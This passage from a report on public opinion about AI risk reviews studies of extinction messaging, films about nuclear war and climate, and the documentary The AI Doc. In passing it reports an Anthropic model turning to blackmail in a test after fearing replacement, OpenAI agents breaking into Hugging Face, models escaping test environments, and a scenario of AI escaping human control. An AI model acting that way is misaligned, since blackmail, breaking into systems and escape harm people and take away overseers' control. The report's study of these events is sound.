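The result for loss of control was inconclusive, even though the articles were about catastrophic risk. This may be because Hou and colleagues asked different questions about control before and after the reading, to avoid repetition, which could have hidden a change in opinion. They also asked different questions about safety testing, which could have exaggerated a change. The effect on opinion of AI's impact on society is more reliable, because that question was the same both times. Hou and colleagues analysed the change only within the group that read these articles and did not compare it with the groups that read neutral ones.

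Telling people directly what AI is may affect their views more than changing the verbs used to describe it. In a pilot survey described in FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026), 250 people each read one of five short definitions of AI as a process that finds patterns in data. Afterwards, 21% said their understanding had changed, and the two best definitions made people less inclined to describe AI as conscious. Every participant read a definition, so there was again no comparison group. The pilot also took place before July 2022, when most people had never used a chatbot.

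### Whether extinction distracts from present harms

Some researchers think warnings about extinction do harm, whether or not people believe them. A 2023 *Nature* editorial, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and Lajoie, likewise argues that a focus on extinction may keep society from dealing with the harm AI is already doing. If attention is limited, time spent on a speculative catastrophe leaves less for biased software, false information and lost jobs.

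Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether reading about AI's existential risks distracts people from its immediate harms. They ran three experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people from Prolific: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Three groups each saw five news headlines with opening lines, all about existential risks, immediate risks or benefits, depending on the group. A control group saw no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ between groups in subject but not in tone.

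The table compares people who saw the headlines about existential risk with the control group. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted their results for the large number of hypotheses they tested.

| What people rated | Scale | First test | Repeat in June |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–5 | +0.18 | +0.12, not significant |
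| Impact of immediate harm if it happens | 1–10 | −0.42, borderline | +0.11, not significant |
| Likelihood of immediate harm within ten years | 1–10 | +0.36, not significant | +0.07, not significant |

The headlines made existential harm seem more plausible both times. Distraction from present harms would appear as falls in the other three rows, and the only fall there is the −0.42 for impact in May. It just missed significance after the adjustment and did not reappear in the larger repeat. In the June experiment, people still rated immediate harms above existential ones, both on how likely they were and on how capable AI was of causing them.

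In Hoes and Gilardi's study, five headlines raised the first rating by 0.25 to 0.28 points on a scale with as many steps as Clearer Thinking's, and they needed thousands of people to measure that reliably. The Clearer Thinking study had only 403 people, so it could easily have missed an effect of that size.

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who had made the distraction argument, said after the paper appeared that he had been wrong, though he had changed his mind more than a year earlier. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes his response. He distinguished between distracting individuals and distracting the groups that lobby for policy, and thought neither had happened. He argued that since President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, people campaigning on present harms and on catastrophic risk had often benefited from each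 other's work, even though they were generally unwilling to cooperate.

The LessWrong post makes the stronger claim that headlines about existential risk clearly raise concern about immediate harms. The evidence for this is weak, because the increase found in February was smaller in June and no longer significant.

Other critics accept the experiment but think it misses the main problem. People can give both kinds of harm high ratings, but governments have limited budgets and newspapers have limited space. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, notes that Hoes and Gilardi's result leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential agendas for governing AI can obscure documented harms, a claim that a survey of individuals cannot settle.

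*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) criticizes this broader version. One form of it holds that talk of extinction creates hype and investment, which draw attention away from present harms. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT's success both attracted investors and made people worry about where AI was heading. The paper does accept that technology executives can cause a distraction when they resist regulation and promise to regulate themselves.

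News about extinction does not seem to reduce concern about present harms, but a commenter on the LessWrong post pointed out that news about present harms might still reduce concern about extinction. This matters for the strategy Trippenbach and colleagues recommend, because they hope that people worried about jobs and children will also demand protection against the worst outcomes. Hoes and Gilardi's data could help answer the question, since one of their groups read only about immediate risks.

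### Hopeful messages

Positive information about AI can also change people's attitudes, though its effects seem to spread less to other subjects. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, gave 2,142 Americans either a text about how AI can save energy, a text about how much energy it uses, or no text. People then rated AI's effect on the environment from −100 to +100. The average rating was 8.5 among those given no text. The positive text raised it by about 21 points, and the negative text lowered it by about 29.

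The negative text also lowered people's expectations of what AI would do for humanity by about 11 points, although it dealt only with energy. The positive text had no clear effect on that question. People may generalise more easily from bad news, but Brodeur and colleagues point out that the positive text was about energy-saving technology in buildings, while the negative one was about AI in general.

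Opinions about policy changed less than beliefs did. The negative text raised support for stricter environmental rules on AI companies by about 5 points on a scale of the same length, less than a fifth of its effect on beliefs about the environment. This may be partly because the control group already supported such rules, with an average of about 42. Both texts also made people rate themselves as less well informed about AI and the environment, by roughly 4 to 5 points out of 100, possibly because they realised the subject was more complicated than they had thought.

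Optimistic messages about AI are less convincing when they make large promises. In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious played scripts to groups of conservative and liberal men and women, who turned a dial to show how they felt from moment to moment. The firm's *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) reports that many of them did not believe an optimistic script about rapid gains in health, food production and the economy. They also rejected the script's claims that AI would solve its own energy problem and be an endlessly patient tutor for children.

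*Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, an older paper by Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, reports an experiment in which Americans who read a single sentence linking AI to social progress supported AI more than those who read one comparing it to Pandora's box. Pictures of menacing robots from films had no effect by themselves.

### Who delivers the warning

Brodeur and colleagues also varied the messenger, telling half of the people who read a text that it came from a scientist and the other half that it came from a news outlet. The negative text lowered ratings of AI's environmental effect by 28 points when it came from a scientist and by 30 when it came from the news. Almost every other result was also similar for the two messengers. But both were passing on scientific findings, and neither had an obvious stake in AI, so these results are weak evidence of how people would respond to a warning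 from a company head or a campaigner.

In its first script, Engagious told listeners to worry about catastrophic risks because the company heads Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned of them. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. Between the two rounds, more details emerged about the summer's break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, by OpenAI's agents. In the second round, Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with an account of the break-in, which most participants had never heard of. Many were horrified, and catastrophic risks no longer seemed far-fetched to them.

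A real event may well persuade people more than an authority does, but this comparison cannot prove it, because Engagious also changed other things in the script. It added an admission that the danger sounded like science fiction, and it replaced a claim that AI makes people dumber with one that AI is dehumanising. Engagious does not say how many people took part, and focus groups are usually small.

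According to *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists* (2025), Americans view AI scientists more negatively than they view climate scientists or scientists in general, mainly because they think AI research is having unintended consequences. This need not make AI scientists poor messengers for a warning about such consequences, since their audience already suspects the problem.

Agreement among scientists may persuade people more than any single speaker does. *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) reports two experiments in which messages about a scientific consensus increased support for AI. A warning about extinction could hardly use this method honestly, because AI researchers disagree widely about that risk. When a 2023 survey asked them a question much like the one at Harvard, their median estimate was 5% and their mean was 16.2%,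 so a minority must have given much higher figures than the rest.

### Making a distant danger feel close

Trippenbach and colleagues think extinction messages are weak partly because people can't connect them to their own lives. Two experiments on other subjects suggest that a writer can create such a connection. *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that asks people about their circumstances and then helps them write a story in which a danger has already affected them. One experiment, with 1,007 people, was about cuts to science funding, and participants imagined waiting 14 months to see a medical specialist. The other, with 894 people, was about a cyberattack on satellites.

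Ashkinaze and colleagues compared these writers with people who read an expert's story on the same subject and with people who used the program to write about something unrelated. In the two experiments, the personal story made the danger feel 0.36 and 0.38 standard deviations closer than the expert's story did.

A feeling of closeness did not always change what people wanted done. People who had written about satellites supported protective policies more than people who had read the expert's story, by 0.54 standard deviations. At that difference, a randomly chosen writer would be more supportive than a randomly chosen reader about 65% of the time. For science funding, the difference between writers and readers was only 0.16 standard deviations, and there was no clear difference between the writers and people who had written about something unrelated. Ashkinaze and colleagues had expected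 a larger effect for satellites because the subject is less polarising.

People who knew little about the subject changed most, as in the Harvard study. Among these people in the science experiment, support for funding was 0.32 standard deviations higher after reading the personal story than after reading the expert's. For everyone else, the difference was close to zero. Both studies suggest that information has its largest effect on people who are new to it. Neither shows that a personal story would work for the loss of control of AI, which is harder to imagine than a cancelled appointment.

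### How long the effects last

Kestin and Soares surveyed their audience straight after the event, and Hou and colleagues, Hoes and Gilardi, and Clearer Thinking each measured opinion in a single session, so their results cannot show whether anyone felt differently a week later. If people answer surveys from whatever comes to mind, as Zaller argued, a warning should have its greatest effect in the first few minutes. If half the effect wore off every month, the 6.4-point rise at Harvard would shrink to 0.8 points after three months, far too little for a second survey of 89 people to detect.

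The effects of warnings could also build up with repetition. Hou and colleagues point out that anthropomorphic language might matter when people encounter it every day for years, even though one sitting changed nothing. A talk may also have delayed effects that a survey taken as people leave would miss, if it leads someone to read the book or argue about it with friends.

### Why a weak slogan can be a strong argument

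Extinction came last as a slogan in a message test in October 2025. Five months later, a third of the audience at an hour-long talk on extinction at Harvard raised their estimates of the danger. These results are compatible because the studies asked people to do different things. Someone whose estimate doubled during the talk might still think a petition about jobs more likely to succeed than one about extinction, which would count against extinction in the message test.

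A single sentence is also too short to answer the reader's first objection. Someone who reads that AI could kill everyone will probably wonder how, but the next message appears before they get an answer. The Harvard audience heard the reasoning, then the objections and the replies to them. Engagious reached a similar conclusion from its focus groups. The script that worked best began with jobs, children and privacy, moved on to the Hugging Face break-in, and only then raised the possibility that AI could threaten humanity.

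Campaigners may not always need to convince people of the extinction risk to win support for policies. People in Engagious's first round supported six specific policies, including mandatory incident reporting and a way to switch AI off in a crisis, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. But helping the public understand the danger itself takes longer than reading a slogan, and few people give an hour to a subject that does not already interest them. The Harvard event was based on a book whose title is itself a stark warning of extinction. It drew about 180 people, and of the 89 whose answers could be matched, only 16 had heard little or nothing about the subject before.

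## What earlier films did to opinion about large dangers

The Harvard talk reached about 180 people, most of whom already cared about the subject. A film can reach millions, including many who only want entertainment. Researchers have studied the audiences of three films about large dangers. *The Day After* (1983) is a television drama about a nuclear attack on the American Midwest. *The Day After Tomorrow* (2004) is a disaster film about a sudden ice age, and *An Inconvenient Truth* (2006) is a documentary in which Al Gore, a former US vice-president, explains climate change.

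### Absorption in a story

Green and Brock (2000), in *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives*, use the term transportation for being deep in a story, and define it as a blend of attention, mental imagery and feeling. A person in this state may not notice somebody entering the room. To measure it, they have readers rate 15 statements from 1 to 7, on matters such as how easily they could picture the events and whether their mind wandered, so total scores run from 15 to 105.

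Green and Brock suggest that an absorbed reader is less likely to dispute a story's claims. To doubt a claim, she has to stop and recall facts that contradict it, which takes her out of the story. Stories also tend to imply their claims rather than state them, so there is less to object to. The effect may be stronger because a vivid story can feel like something the reader has lived through, and because she may give more weight to the beliefs of characters she likes.

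In Green and Brock's first experiment, 97 students read a true story about a psychiatric patient who stabs a little girl to death in a shopping mall. Readers who were more absorbed in the story thought such killings were more common. They were also more in favor of restricting psychiatric patients' freedom, though that difference could be due to chance. Green and Brock told some readers that the story was a newspaper report and others that it was fiction, but this made little difference to either absorption or beliefs.

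One murder is almost no evidence of how often murders happen, so being absorbed in a story can apparently change a reader's belief without giving them a good reason to change it. That should worry anyone who wants a film to be accurate as well as persuasive.

Green and Brock tested whether people who already think the world is violent find such a story more absorbing. They asked 50 people about their beliefs several weeks before giving them the story, and those beliefs did not predict how absorbed the readers became. In a later experiment with 258 people, instructions that made readers less absorbed also weakened the story's effect on their beliefs.

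The evidence that absorbed people argue back less is weaker. When the students listed their thoughts, they wrote things like "Horrifying", which Green and Brock could not classify as agreement or disagreement. In another experiment, absorbed readers found fewer false notes in the story. That fits the theory, but the effect could also run the other way, because noticing false notes makes it harder to become absorbed.

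On average, stories have a modest effect. *Meta-analytic evidence for the persuasive effect of narratives* (Braddock and Dillard, 2016) combined dozens of studies and found a correlation of 0.17 between encountering a story and holding beliefs that agree with it, and 0.19 for attitudes. If half the participants get the story and scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.19 means that a randomly chosen person who got the story will agree with it more than a randomly chosen person who did not about 61% of the time. The equivalent figure for fear appeals was 58%. The correlation for behaviour was 0.23, but it came from only five studies.

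Stories about health seem to persuade less. *Impact of narratives on persuasion in health communication* combined 25 studies and found a correlation of only 0.063, equivalent to about 54%. Audio and video stories had a measurable effect, but printed ones did not.

### Who buys a ticket

In an experiment, the researcher decides who gets the story, but cinema audiences choose for themselves. This creates a selection effect, which distorts comparisons because people who watch a film differ from people who don't. Suppose 75% of the people who will see a film about a danger are already worried about it, compared with 60% of everyone else, and the film raises the share among viewers by five points. The share of worried people would then be 20 points higher among viewers than among everyone else, but the film would have caused only five of those points.

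| Share worried | Before the film | After the film | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who see it | 75% | 80% | +5 |
| People who don't | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| Gap | 15 points | 20 points | +5 |

A pollster who interviews people only after they have had the chance to see a film will find a 20-point gap between viewers and non-viewers, but 15 points of that gap existed before anyone saw it. The same problem would affect a poll of people who had seen *The AI Doc*, a documentary about AI.

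Researchers often adjust for traits such as age, education and party, but this removes only the part of the gap that those traits explain. If the traits account for 9 of the 15 points, the adjusted gap is 11 points, still more than twice the film's real effect. With AI, the adjustment might remove even less of the gap, since the 12 traits in the Clearer Thinking study explained only 8% of the variance in concern.

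The best-known study of *The Day After Tomorrow* has this weakness. In the film, global warming shuts down an Atlantic current and the northern hemisphere freezes within days. Anthony Leiserowitz, a researcher on climate opinion, surveyed Americans a week before the release and again four weeks later, and did extra interviews with people who had seen the film (*Before and After The Day After Tomorrow*, 2004). In a later article about the study, also titled *The Day After Tomorrow*, he reported that 83% of viewers were concerned about global warming, compared with 72% of non-viewers. Viewers remained more worried than non-viewers after he adjusted for demographic and political differences.

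Some of that 11-point gap probably existed before the film, since people who care about the climate had more reason to see it. Even if the film caused the whole gap, only about 10% of Americans saw it, so the national figure would have risen by about 1.1 points, too little for an ordinary poll to detect.

Surveying the same people before and after a film avoids comparing viewers with non-viewers, who may already differ. For *Does tomorrow ever come?* (2006), Lowe, Brown and colleagues approached people who had just bought tickets at a cinema in Norwich, England, in June 2004. Of these, 301 completed questionnaires both before the film and straight after it. Only 5% of them said they came partly because they were interested in climate or environmental films, while 74% said they had liked the trailer.

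Average concern about climate change rose from 4.20 to 4.39 on a five-point scale. About 61% of viewers gave the same answer before and after the film, 26% became more concerned and 12% became less concerned. On average, viewers also became more concerned about radioactive waste and the loss of species, which suggests they felt a general unease about the environment as well as responding to the film's subject. Little besides the film could have changed their minds in two hours, though some may have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted.

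The viewers also became less likely to expect climate change in their own lifetimes, with the average falling from 5.55 to 5.32 on an eight-point scale. Many did not believe that the world could freeze in days, and seeing climate change shown that way may have made all of it harder to believe. A month later, Lowe and colleagues held discussions with 11 of the viewers, one of whom complained of not knowing "where the truth ended and Hollywood started".

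In the American study, by contrast, viewers were more likely than non-viewers to believe that global warming could cause a new ice age. The two results are compatible, because people can believe that something could happen without expecting to see it. Together, they suggest that an exaggerated film can raise concern and spread its dubious science while making the danger seem more remote.

People were unsure of the facts, so they looked for more information. According to Leiserowitz, visits to several climate websites rose from 10 days before the film's release until 19 days after it. The increase began before the public could see the film, so trailers and news coverage must have caused at least part of it. Two research organisations that launched special websites on the day of the release missed the first week of interest.

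### From willingness to action

*An Inconvenient Truth* kept closer to the science. In one survey, 72% of the American climate and earth scientists who had seen and rated the film called it somewhat or very reliable, according to The Conversation, a website where academics write for the public. The film also ended with things viewers could do, such as driving less or changing a light bulb.

Nolan (2010), in *"An Inconvenient Truth" Increases Knowledge, Concern, and Willingness to Reduce Greenhouse Gases*, studied cinema-goers and students who watched the film. Afterwards, both groups knew more about the causes of global warming, were more concerned about the environment and were more willing to cut their emissions. When Nolan followed up the students a month later, that willingness had not necessarily led to action.

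Some people acted in response to *An Inconvenient Truth*, at least briefly. In *The Al Gore Effect*, Jacobsen (2011) studied sales of carbon offsets (payments to projects that reduce emissions) at a non-profit called Carbonfund. He compared sales within ten miles of the 1,389 postal areas where cinemas showed the film with sales further away. In the two months after the release, sales in the nearer places were about 50% higher than the usual relationship between the two groups would predict.

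This design handles selection better than a survey of viewers, because it compares places rather than comparing people who chose to watch the film with people who did not. People near the cinemas bought more offsets even in ordinary months, but Jacobsen measured the change in that difference, so a constant gap could not explain the result. Sales in both groups of places followed similar patterns before the release and again a few months after it. The estimate could still include the effect of local publicity, such as a newspaper review when the film opened in town.

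The 50% rise amounted to only 182 extra offsets, worth about $16,000. Jacobsen estimated that the film led to about 7,300 extra purchases nationwide, generously assuming that every seller gained as much as Carbonfund. Those purchases would have cancelled a year's emissions from 5,500 of the more than 100 million American households. The increase had disappeared by October, and purchases did not rise again a year later, when those offsets would have come up for renewal. Carbonfund did not remind customers that their year was up, so some may have forgotten rather than lost interest.

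National polls moved in the same direction, but it is hard to tell how much Gore's film contributed. The share of Americans who told Pew that human activity was warming the earth rose from 41% to 50% during the summer of its release. In Gallup's polls, the share who worried a great deal about global warming rose from 36% in March 2006 to 41% a year later, but it had already risen by ten points between 2004 and 2006, before the film came out. The film may have been a result of growing interest as well as a cause of it.

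An average can also hide a large effect on a few people. The researcher who wrote the article in The Conversation had given climate change little thought before seeing the film. The film led to arguments with relatives who rejected the science, then to a website, Skeptical Science, and eventually to a research career. A study of offset sales would miss a change like that, though one person's memory can't show how often such changes happen.

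### The people who did not watch

ABC, then one of the three big American television networks, broadcast *The Day After* on 20 November 1983. About 100 million people watched it, according to *Remember! it's Only a Movie!* (Overpeck, 2012). More than half of American adults saw it, and most of the others could hardly avoid hearing about it.

For *Fallout From The Day After* (1989), Schofield and Pavelchak surveyed households two weeks before the film was broadcast and the same people again afterwards. In the second survey, nuclear war was more salient to them, and they thought they had less chance of surviving one and had less desire to survive. They also felt less able to help prevent a war, yet more of them said they intended to take part in activities against nuclear weapons. Under Witte's model of fear, people who feel helpless should act less, so the rise in intentions counts against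 the model, unless people didn't act on those intentions.

Many of these changes appeared in the whole sample, including people who had not seen the film. Schofield and Pavelchak conclude that the controversy around the broadcast added to its effect. Campaigners for a nuclear freeze (a halt to the growth of nuclear arsenals) organised viewing parties and handed out discussion guides. Members of one doctors' group appeared on more than 150 television programmes around the time of the broadcast, and conservative commentators attacked the film before seeing it.

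Changes among non-viewers make a film's effect harder to calculate. Suppose that half the country watches a film, and concern then rises by eight points among viewers and five among everyone else. The difference suggests that watching added three points, or 1.5 points across the whole country. But if news about the film caused the five-point rise that both groups shared, the film's total effect was 6.5 points. If something else caused that rise, such as the dispute that autumn over American missiles in Europe, the total effect was only 1.5 points. The household survey had no group of Americans who had heard nothing about the film, so its results could not be used to tell which explanation was right.

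*The Day After* barely changed opinions on policy and did not transform views of weapons or nuclear war. For *Before and after the day after*, Crossen, Smith and colleagues (1986) surveyed Americans by telephone on the evening of the broadcast, before and after the film. They also examined messages to the White House, Congress, ABC, counselling services and anti-nuclear groups, and found no sign of a new mass campaign. The one surprise was a change in President Reagan's favour, as many people had expected the film to hurt him.

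Viewers don't learn how to prevent a nuclear war from a film about its horror. Overpeck describes two politically active families who watched such a film for a television news programme. The family that supported a freeze on nuclear weapons thought the film would make people less complacent, and the family that supported a strong nuclear arsenal called it propaganda. Neither changed its position. There were also few people left to persuade, since about eight in ten respondents in some polls supported a freeze by 1982.

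Politicians also helped shape the response. Straight after the film, ABC interviewed Secretary of State George Shultz, who agreed that nuclear war was unacceptable and said American policy already rested on that idea. This may partly explain why Reagan gained, though some people may have answered the survey before they heard the interview.

Reagan had seen the film in advance. In a diary entry quoted by Mental Floss, he called it "very effective" and said it had left him "greatly depressed". He took it as a reason to maintain a nuclear deterrent and make sure there was never a nuclear war. Overpeck found no immediate effect on Reagan's foreign policy, and Reagan went on placing missiles in Europe.

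### Nuclear war and AI as film subjects

Trippenbach and colleagues treat *The Day After* as having changed opinion and policy. The audience studies support that claim for salience and feelings, but not for policy. Trippenbach and colleagues also argue that nuclear war felt real to people who remembered the Second World War, whereas an AI catastrophe has no precedent. If they are right, it would be harder for a film about AI to change opinion and policy.

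That argument is weaker for the Americans who watched *The Day After*. Few had lived in a bombed city, and anyone under 40 was too young to remember the war. Most knew about such destruction from photographs, films and school. *The Day After Tomorrow* also counts against the argument, because no living person had experienced an ice age, yet viewers were slightly more concerned after seeing the film.

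It is easier to defend the more modest argument that a film about AI may need real events to make its danger believable. Engagious found much the same when it put the break-in at Hugging Face into its script. Photographs of Hiroshima show something that happened, while viewers know that the robots in *Terminator* were invented. In *Transportation Into Narrative Worlds*, a study of 152 students, those who found a story more realistic were also more absorbed in it.

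A film about losing control of AI also has more to explain than *The Day After* did. Viewers in 1983 already knew what a nuclear bomb does, so the film could spend its time on farmers, doctors and soldiers after the attack, and its writer could draw on a congressional report about the effects of nuclear war. An AI film has to show how a computer program could threaten people at all, and experts disagree about how likely that is. Long explanations may break the absorption that makes stories persuasive, although *An Inconvenient Truth*, the documentary about Al Gore's lecture, consisted largely of explanation and still found an audience.

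Unfamiliarity could also help a film about AI change opinion. In one poll in late 1981, three-quarters of Americans said they expected a nuclear war within a few years, so *The Day After* could do little to make them think it more likely. Many people have heard much less about how AI could escape human control, and at Harvard the listeners who knew least were the most likely to raise their estimates.

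Officials could answer a film about AI the way Shultz answered *The Day After*. A president could agree that losing control of AI would be terrible and argue that the United States must therefore build it before China does. Many Americans already think the country needs to develop AI faster than China. A frightened viewer might accept that argument as readily as the case for slowing down, unless the film gave her a way to judge between them.

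An AI film is also unlikely to get the audience that ABC had. About 62% of the American households watching television that evening were tuned to *The Day After*, at a time when viewers had far fewer programmes to choose from. Today most viewers can choose from thousands of films, so the audience for one about AI will probably be smaller and more worried about AI to begin with. Most other people will know the film only from news reports, short clips and what politicians say about it.

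## How The AI Doc and online video explain AI risk, and how accurately

*The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist* (2026) is an American documentary about Daniel Roher, who is expecting his first child and wants to know what AI will do to the world. Roher, who won an Oscar for his previous documentary, *Navalny*, directed the film with Charlie Tyrell. They made it for people who know little about AI. Several online videos, some with millions of views, are also aimed at the general public.

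### How the film is built

According to Silverstein's (2026) report from the Sundance premiere, *"The AI Doc" Asks the Question No One Wants to Answer*, Roher's team spoke to about 140 people before filming, and he then interviewed more than 40 of them. He first asks what AI is, which even the experts find hard to answer.

Roher begins with the people most alarmed about AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky talks calmly about the sudden extermination of humanity. Tristan Harris, who co-founded the Center for Humane Technology, a non-profit that campaigns on technology's harms, says he has friends working on AI risk who think their children "won't see high school". Roher then learns that his wife, the film-maker Caroline Lindy, is pregnant, and he looks for more hopeful people. They tell him that AI will help cure diseases and that there has never been a better time to have a child.

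In the rest of the film, journalists and former employees describe how AI companies build their systems and what harm AI already does, and Roher questions Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. According to Common Sense Media's review for parents, *The AI Doc*, this part covers the race between the five biggest companies, in which speed may matter more than safety. Roher ends up calling himself an "apocaloptimist", which Engadget's *The AI Doc explores how we can survive an uncertain AI future* defines as someone who knows the dangers but believes that people can still influence what happens.

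Stop-motion animation and Roher's drawings illustrate the harder ideas and his state of mind. Some interviewees also make helpful comparisons. One says that a very capable AI might regard people as people regard ants, mostly leaving them alone but destroying whole colonies to build a road. This explains in a few seconds why an AI could be dangerous without hating anyone.

The film first alarms viewers and then reassures them. The same person can express either reaction to a pollster on different days. The optimists in the film mostly talk about benefits, so if the affect heuristic applies, viewers might feel calmer after the second part without having learned anything about the risk that frightened them in the first.

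The order also matters for people who stop watching early. Cinema audiences usually stay to the end, but anyone at home who turns off the 104-minute film after half an hour will have heard mainly from the alarmed experts.

### Who has seen it

Focus Features released the film in 786 American cinemas on 27 March 2026. It earned $646,020 in its first weekend and $1.27 million by 9 April, according to The Numbers' *The AI Doc* (2026). If tickets cost $12 on average, about 106,000 people saw it in those two weeks, or roughly one American adult in 2,500.

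Many more people may have watched at home. The film was available to rent from 14 April and on the streaming service Peacock from 15 May (When to Stream, *THE AI DOC Gets Peacock Streaming Premiere Date*, 2026). It reached Netflix in the United States on 15 September for a ten-month run (Moore, *Sundance Documentary ‘The AI Doc’ Sets September Netflix Release*, 2026). The Center for Humane Technology announced in *The AI Doc is Now on Netflix + All Major Streaming Platforms* (2026) that hundreds of millions of people could now see the film, though the number who watched it is probably far smaller.

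New York University held a screening of *The AI Doc* with a discussion two days before the film's release (NYU Tisch's *Screening*), and Dartmouth College held one in May. The Center for Humane Technology offers a discussion guide and asks supporters to host screenings. Organised discussion may add to a film's influence, as it seems to have done with *The Day After*.

No pollster or researcher is known to have surveyed viewers about whether the film changed their minds. The closest evidence is Rotten Tomatoes' review page, *The AI Doc* (2026), where 89% of 53 critics and 87% of a little over 100 ticket-buyers liked the film. These figures measure enjoyment among people who chose to see the film and rate it. A survey in the autumn would also have had trouble separating the film's effect from that of the news, because the film reached Netflix in the same month as the public warnings from inside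 the AI companies.

### Complaints that Roher believes everyone

The most common criticism is that Roher rarely challenges anyone. In *The AI Doc is an overwrought hype piece*, a review for The Verge, Pulliam-Moore (2026) says Roher takes frightening statements at face value and asks company heads soft questions. Pulliam-Moore thinks the first half of the film works like a long advertisement for AI because the most extreme speakers on both sides meet so little resistance. Techdirt's *The AI Doc's Falsehoods And False Balance* includes the same passage among several quotations from reviewers but doesn't name him, so its appearance in both articles reflects only one critic's opinion.

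Critics disagree about who fooled Roher. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who wrote the Techdirt article, thinks it was the people predicting disaster. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Movie Review*, calls the film brilliant and thinks that Roher became afraid for roughly the right reasons, but that the optimists then somewhat fooled him. Both critics could be right, since an interviewer who challenges nobody will let through mistakes from either side. Complaints from both sides therefore don't prove that the film was fair, though film-makers sometimes treat them as proof.

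A third complaint, made by a panel of Dartmouth professors after their screening, is that the film draws attention away from present harms and adds to hype and anxiety that help AI companies win investment and customers (Dartmouth's *AI's Future Depends on Today's Choices*). Hoes and Gilardi's experiments count against the idea that warnings of extinction distract people from present harms, but nobody has tested whether such warnings help AI companies sell their products.

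Silverstein quotes Roher calling *The AI Doc* "really a film about my family". In an Associated Press story printed by the Sentinel Colorado, the people who worked on the film describe it as both an introduction to the subject and a nonpartisan call to action. Tallerico (2026), in *AI Doc Sundance Documentary Review*, thinks its best quality is that it tries to start a conversation rather than settle one, though he wanted harder questions about whether anyone but the rich would benefit. ScreenAnarchy's *THE AI DOC Review* (2026) concedes that hearing both sides can sound noncommittal but defends it as a fair reflection of how uncertain the future is.

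These are good reasons for a film to end without a verdict, but they don't excuse factual errors. A director who wants to start a conversation can still check what his guests tell him.

### How much it explains

Both favourable and unfavourable reviewers agree that the film explains little about how AI works. Nonfics' *'The AI Doc' Review* is very favourable but says that Roher spends a long time explaining AI without going deep. A harsher viewer on Rotten Tomatoes found the film incurious about its subject. Engadget, however, says the film is for people who occasionally use a chatbot, not those who follow technology.

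A general audience needs to understand enough to judge the argument, though not the engineering details. Roher could have explained the main point in about a minute. Engineers have a computer adjust billions of numbers until a chatbot's answers score well on examples and tests, rather than writing its behaviour line by line. They can't simply read those numbers to learn what it will do in a new situation. A viewer who knows this can see why the people who build AI might be unable to predict its behaviour, and why they disagree about the danger.

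According to Pulliam-Moore, the film explains only in its third part that AI systems learn patterns from huge amounts of data. By then viewers have heard that AI may exterminate them and may cure their diseases. If the explanation came first, viewers could use it to judge both predictions.

### Three disputed claims

Weiss-Blatt disputes three statements in the film. She writes a newsletter called *AI Panic* and is a committed critic of warnings about extinction, so her objections need checking too.

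The first concerns an experiment in which an Anthropic model resorted to blackmail. Roher asks whether anybody taught it to do that, and Jeffrey Ladish, of Palisade Research, replies that it learned to do so by itself. Weiss-Blatt objects that the victim was fictional and that the researchers put the model under heavy pressure and went through hundreds of prompts to get this result. Ladish's answer could be true in the sense that nobody trained the model to blackmail people, but viewers also need to know how hard the researchers worked to produce the situation. After the premiere, Silverstein wrote that an AI system had learned to blackmail a chief executive because it feared replacement, and did not mention that this happened in a test.

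Connor Leahy, who runs an AI company and campaigns for a long pause, tells Roher that selling a sandwich is more regulated than AI. Weiss-Blatt calls this false, because laws on consumer protection, discrimination, privacy and much else already apply to AI. She is right about those laws, but Leahy may have meant only rules written specifically for the development of powerful systems. Viewers can't check the slogan because it doesn't specify which laws he is counting.

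In the third statement, the journalist Karen Hao warns that data centres could leave people without drinking water. Weiss-Blatt cites figures from Maricopa County in Arizona, where data centres used about 905 million gallons in a year and golf courses used 29 billion. She puts the data centres' share of the county's water at 0.1%. These figures are a good reason to doubt that data centres are draining the county, but they don't rule out a shortage in one town with a small supply. Hao's warning might therefore be accurate for some places but badly misleading as a general statement, and the film would have had to name a place to be accurate.

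### Out of date on arrival

Diane Becker, one of the producers, told the Associated Press that the film was out of date "literally the minute we started making it". It could easily have aged before its premiere, according to Nonfics. Pulliam-Moore points out that by the time it reached cinemas, Altman and Amodei were both in the news over their dealings with the American military, and Roher's questions about their feelings seemed slight.

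Other parts of the film have become more convincing with time, because some of what the interviewees presented as possible has now happened. When the film appeared on Netflix in Romania, the news channel Antena 3 observed that models had since broken out of test environments and company heads had called for a slower pace (*Un documentar nou pe Netflix arată „care-i faza” cu AI-ul* (2026)).

The film will be on Netflix until the summer of 2027, when every interview in it will be at least about a year and a half old. Film-makers can't prevent this, but they can show the date of each interview on screen and rely on claims that go out of date slowly. A statement about what the newest model can do may be wrong within months, whereas the explanation of how engineers train models has stayed accurate for years.

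### The AI 2027 videos

Online video is quicker to make than a film like *The AI Doc*. *AI 2027* is a scenario that describes, month by month, how AI might begin to improve itself and escape human control. The AI Futures Project, a small research group, published it in April 2025. The group's leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, is a former OpenAI employee who also appears in *The AI Doc*. About a million people visited the scenario's web page in the first few weeks, according to a podcast from 80,000 Hours, a career-advice non-profit.

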